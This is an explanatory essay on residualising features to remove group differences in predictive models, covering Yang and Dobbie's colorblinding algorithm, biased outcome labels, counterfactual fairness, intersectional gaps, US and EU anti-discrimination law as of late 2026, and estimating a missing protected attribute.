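Demographic parity rules out every group difference in predictions, whatever its origin. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, object only to a model that uses race directly or gives a feature extra weight because it is a proxy for race. They accept any gap that remains once both effects are removed.

Their example has 50 Black and 50 white defendants, and the model predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date if released. A criminal record is the only feature, and 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have one. The first three rows of the table follow from Yang and Dobbie's regressions. The last row shows the result of applying residualising to the same data.

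| Model | White, record | Black, record | White, no record | Black, no record | White average | Black average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 58% | 91% | 4% | 37% | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 82% | 82% | 11% | 11% | 32% | 68% |
| Race included, then set to its average for everyone | 74% | 74% | 20% | 20% | 37% | 64% |
| Residuals | 88% | 61% | 34% | 7% | 50% | 50% |

Leaving race out raises the weight of a criminal record from 54 to 71 percentage points, because the record partly stands in for race. The third row is Yang and Dobbie's proposed "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, which builds on work by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor and brings the weight back to 54 points. The algorithm changes only the weight, although Yang and Dobbie describe the inputs as purged of their proxy effects. Each defendant's record enters the prediction unchanged, so the gap between the averages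 is still 27 points.

Residualising uses the same weight of 54 points and closes the gap completely by predicting a risk of 88% for a white defendant with a record and 61% for a Black defendant with the same record. This difference is hard to defend if a record means the same thing in both groups, but easier if the police are quicker to arrest Black people, since the same record then reflects different behaviour. Yang and Dobbie sympathise with that concern, but say they know of no government that counts a prior conviction differently depending on the offender's race.

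They write that they know of no definition of algorithmic fairness that requires equal predictions by race. Demographic parity comes very close to requiring this, so the disagreement is about whether to adopt it.

A compromise is to residualise only some features, but the crime data showed that this can bring back much of the gap. Someone also has to decide which differences are legitimate. Yang and Dobbie refuse to sort features in this way because lists of acceptable features are contested, and many features that seem acceptable are strongly correlated with race. But their proposal also involves a judgement about legitimacy, since it lets every difference in the features count. So does residualising all the features, which lets no difference count.

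### Biased outcome labels

Adjusting the features does not change the outcome labels, so any bias in the labels may still carry over to the model, depending on the form of the bias.

Let Y* be the true outcome, and suppose that the record is off by the same amount c for everyone in group 1, so that Y = Y* + cA. The weight that a linear regression gives to the residual is

Cov(R, Y)/Var(R) = Cov(R, Y*)/Var(R) + c·Cov(R, A)/Var(R).

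The last term is zero because R is uncorrelated with A, so the bias has no effect on the weight and shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount. In a regression on the original feature X, the corresponding term is c·Cov(X, A)/Var(X), so the model learns part of the bias through the proxy.

In the earlier four-person example, the recorded outcomes were 13 and 17 in group 0 and 16 and 20 in group 1. The regression on residuals predicted 14.5 and 18.5 in each group. If the records are 1.5 too low in group 0 and 1.5 too high in group 1, these predictions are exactly right, and the regression on X and A, which fitted the records perfectly, has an RMSE of 1.5 against the true outcomes. If the records are correct, the regression on X and A is exactly right instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so we cannot use accuracy on those data to tell whether the records are correct.

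Residualising does not remove bias that varies within a group. Imagine a firm with equal numbers of men and women, all of whom perform equally well. Half of the women and none of the men have taken long parental leave, and managers rate those women 10 points too low. Code leave as 1 and no leave as 0. The residual is 0.5 for women who took leave, −0.5 for other women and 0 for men. A regression of the ratings on this residual gives it a weight of −10, which leads to these predictions:

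| Employees | Prediction minus correct rating |
|---|---|
| Women who took leave | −7.5 |
| Men | −2.5 |
| Other women | +2.5 |

Men and women have the same average prediction, as demographic parity requires. But the women the managers underrated still rank last, and the compensation goes to women who did not need it.

Biased labels can also hide a real difference between groups. A widely used American health-care algorithm predicted patients' spending as a stand-in for their medical needs and gave Black patients risk scores that were too low. If Black patients' needs were greater on average, equalising the groups' average scores would still leave Black patients' scores too low.

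Yang and Dobbie admit that their main proposal does not address biased labels, and they recommend choosing an outcome that is less prone to measurement error. They also propose a second algorithm, which fits the regression to white defendants only and applies it to everyone. This could help if arrests are a more accurate measure of reoffending among white people. But Black defendants' criminal records still enter the predictions unadjusted, so any bias in those records remains.

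### When a residual is what the attribute did not cause

Reading a residual as the part of a feature that A did not cause requires assumptions beyond the regression, which research on counterfactual fairness sets out. Kusner and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2017, call a prediction counterfactually fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person's A been different, along with everything that A affects. Predictions satisfy this if they use only quantities that A does not affect. In one example, they regressed law students' grades and admission test scores on race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year results.

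The calculation is the same as in ordinary residualising, but the interpretation depends on a causal model:

X = a + bA + U,

where b is the effect of A on the feature and U contains all the other influences, none of which A affects. If a person's A changed by one unit, X would change by b and so would the regression's prediction. The residual would stay the same. This argument needs the regression slope to equal the causal effect, and the effect to be the same for everyone.

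The regression slope can differ from the protected attribute's effect on the feature if the data cover only a selected group. Suppose skill has the same normal distribution among women and men, so sex has no effect on it. A firm hires only men with above-average skill and women more than one standard deviation above average. Among its employees, women average 1.53 standard deviations above the population mean and men average 0.80. Residualising on the firm's data would subtract 0.73 standard deviations more from a woman's skill than from a man's. This would remove an advantage that exists only because the firm required more skill of women. Baer and colleagues explain that when two variables both affect a third, such as hiring, looking only at cases with a particular value of the third can create a relation between the other two.

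A slope that equals the average effect may still be wrong for individuals. Suppose discrimination lowers a feature by 20 points for half of the women in a dataset and doesn't affect it for the others. Residualising in effect adds 10 points to every woman's value, which leaves the first half 10 points too low and the others 10 points too high.

Imagining that a person's race were different can mean different things. The person might have the same family and only look different to an employer, or might have grown up in another neighbourhood with parents of different means. The regression subtracts the whole difference between the groups' averages, including any part that comes from family wealth.

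Independence between R and A is not evidence that A had no effect on a person's life. Baer and colleagues give an example in which one variable affects another along two paths whose effects cancel, leaving the two variables independent. They note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs the variables to produce it. Residualising constructs R in this way, since A changes X by b and the subtraction reverses that change.

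None of this undermines the statistical claim. An analyst doesn't need a causal model to check whether two groups have the same distribution of predictions in the data. The causal assumptions matter when someone argues that the residual is what a person deserves credit for.

### Attributes that nobody adjusted for

Residualising a feature on sex guarantees nothing about how the residuals relate to age, religion or disability. It can even create a gap between groups that had the same average. In the earlier group of four women and four men, three of the women and one of the men are over 50. Suppose a feature is 10 higher for women and 5 lower for people over 50. The two effects offset each other, so people over 50 and younger people both average 2.5. Residualising on sex alone removes the difference between the women's and men's averages, which had offset the effect of age, so people over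 50 then average 3.75 less than younger people.

Adjusting for sex and race in separate columns can also leave gaps between their combinations, as an earlier example showed. Lee and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", a term from Kearns and colleagues. In the COMPAS data, Lee's team applied their method only to the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants, as some earlier studies had done. The gap between those two groups shrank, but gaps remained between men and women and among the other ethnic groups. Equalising predictions across all combinations of sex and detailed ethnicity brought all the averages closer together but made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

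Predictions that are independent of sex and ethnicity taken together are also independent of each separately. Unrecorded attributes are a harder problem, because an analyst can neither adjust for them nor measure how predictions differ between the groups they define.

### Treating people differently by group

Suppose two applicants both have a value of 60 on some feature. The first belongs to a group that averages 50 and the second to a group that averages 60, so their residuals are 10 and 0. A lender that requires a residual above 5 approves the first and rejects the second, although they differ only in their group. This rule requires a value above 55 from the first group and above 65 from the second.

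Residualising reduces what American lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. But it does so by adjusting people's features according to the protected attribute, which the same lawyers call disparate treatment.

Its defenders can reply that a score of 60 means different things in the two groups. Yang and Dobbie cite the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, who argues that in a society with racial bias, respecting people as individuals often requires attention to race, because race affects what can be inferred from a person's record. This argument is strong if the feature is biased against the lower-scoring group, but weak if the feature measures the same thing equally well in both groups.

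The legal dispute depends partly on when a model uses A. Yang and Dobbie separate the estimation step, which sets a model's weights, from the prediction step, which applies them to a person. Their colorblinding algorithm uses individuals' race only in estimation. They argue that this use should not trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and compare it with collecting data on race in the census. Other scholars disagree, including Prince and Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote as writing that the procedure explicitly discriminates by group to prevent the effects of discrimination.

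Residualising is harder to defend on these grounds because it uses each person's A also in the prediction step. Yang and Dobbie call such algorithms "a potentially different story", though they mention scholars who think courts might allow them as a form of affirmative action. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic about fairness methods in general. They expect courts to treat many as "algorithmic affirmative action", and read the cases on university admissions as barring numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which makes Ho and Xiang's reading more plausible.

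Those constitutional arguments mainly concern public bodies, but employers and lenders face specific statutes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Residualising a test score on sex seems to be such an adjustment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows a statistically sound scoring system to consider age, but not to count an elderly applicant's age against them. Residualising credit history on age seems to count it against them, since the regression in the earlier example subtracts 21 years from a 70-year-old's history and only 5 from a 30-year-old's.

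In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley criticise the alternative of using A only in training to try to equalise selection rates. Such a model has to rely on other features that reveal A. In their hiring example, it rewards long hair, which is irrelevant to the job but more common among women, so it helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. They argue that if the aim is equal selection rates, using A openly, for example to set a separate cut-off for each group, is more accurate and keeps the order of candidates within each group.

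Their criticism applies to LEACE if someone uses it to equalise selection rates, but not to Yang and Dobbie's algorithm, which does not have that aim. The criticism also explains why residualising is attractive despite the legal risk. With a linear model, subtracting group averages does not change the order of people within each group for any given set of weights.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

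US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact rules since an executive order of April 2025. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the change for lenders. From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a practice with a discriminatory effect even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a final rule of April 2026.

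The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations have sued to overturn it. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders have to follow the rule while the case continues. The court has scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027.

The same change is happening outside lending. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyses the health department's final rule eliminating disparate impact under Title VI.

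Many state laws, including New Jersey's, still recognise disparate impact. The lending rule also leaves liability under the Fair Housing Act unchanged (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (NFHA, 2026).

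Lenders now face less federal pressure to reduce group differences, but they are still banned from treating applicants differently by race or sex. The case for residualising therefore depends more on state law and on the lender's own view of fairness.

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment tools, to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data include ethnicity, religion and health. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. These conditions suit a method that needs A only for training better than they suit residualising, which would require the lender to keep asking new applicants for their ethnicity.

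Sex and age are outside the Act's category of sensitive data, so using them does not require the exception, but other laws can restrict their use. Lee and colleagues note that EU law forbids insurers to use gender as an input to a price. A premium calculated from residuals on gender would depend on the customer's gender, so it would probably break this rule.

### Estimating an attribute that is missing

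An organisation that does not know people's A may try to estimate it. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* proposes a way to do this without a single labelled example. It assumes that some features have different distributions in different groups, and it looks for groups that would explain the pattern in the data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at each group's size and its distribution of the chosen features.
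2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group.
3. Re-estimate the sizes and distributions, weighting people by those probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
4. Regress every feature on the final probabilities, with an intercept, and keep the residuals.

Steps 1 to 3 are the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard method for data with hidden groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the relation between its predictions and the estimated groups, so their results reflect both the residuals and the penalty.

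The data may not contain enough information to find the groups. If there are two groups and the only feature is home ownership, the data provide one number, the overall share of owners. The model has three unknowns, the size of one group and the share of owners in each of the two, so many combinations fit equally well. With two groups and only yes-or-no features, the analyst needs at least three features, and even three may not be enough.

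The groups also have to be far apart. With two groups of equal size and one normally distributed feature, the averages must differ by 3.3 standard deviations for the best guess of someone's group to be right 95% of the time. Few real features differ that much between women and men or between ethnic groups. Even clearly separate clusters may not match the protected attribute. For the Adult data, the researchers estimated sex from age, marital status and relationship status. The algorithm isn't given anyone's sex, so it could easily separate married from unmarried people instead.

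The estimates matched the true attribute with an AUC of 0.70 for sex in the Adult data, 0.62 for race in COMPAS and 0.57, little better than guessing, for sex in a dataset on heart arrhythmia. The next table shows the effect on predictions, with gaps in percentage points. The last column comes from a model that used the true attribute.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no adjustment | Accuracy, estimated attribute | Gap, no adjustment | Gap, estimated attribute | Gap, true attribute |
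|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6% | 83.7% | 8.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 67.8% | 17.1 | 13.2 | 12.2 |

The paper's figures show that the gap on the Adult data fell by about a third, to 5.8 points, although the paper describes it as near zero after an improvement of about 50%. The new method's accuracy on those data also had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across random splits, compared with 0.1 for the unadjusted model.

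A larger problem is that, for their own method, the researchers report the gap between groups defined by the estimated attribute. A small gap between estimated groups does not imply a small one between women and men, so the close match with the last column may be misleading. They acknowledge in their conclusion that errors in the estimates may limit the protection for the true groups.

A simple calculation shows how large that limit can be. Let Â be a least-squares prediction of A from some proxies, and let X be another feature that is related to those proxies only through A. The regression of X on Â finds the right slope, which is the gap between the true groups' averages. But Â varies less than A does, so subtracting that slope times Â removes too little. The share of the gap that remains is

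1 − Var(Â)/Var(A).

With two equally large groups and one normally distributed proxy, an AUC of 0.70 means that Â has only 12% of the variance of A, so residualising on Â leaves 88% of the gap in X. The adjustment works better when X is itself one of the proxies that the regression used to predict A. Its residual is then uncorrelated with the true A, for the same reason as in LEACE. This is not guaranteed if the EM algorithm estimates A, because the algorithm never uses the true attribute.

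Using an estimate of the protected attribute also treats members of the same group differently, as in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example. Suppose two women have the same value of a feature, but the model gives one a 90% probability of being a woman and the other 20%. If the regression slope on that probability is 10, their residuals differ by 7.

Estimating the protected attribute does not clearly avoid the legal problem either. According to Mondaq, using neutral-looking criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic still counts as intentional discrimination under the new American credit rule. A lender that estimates applicants' race to adjust their scores would have to explain why that is different.
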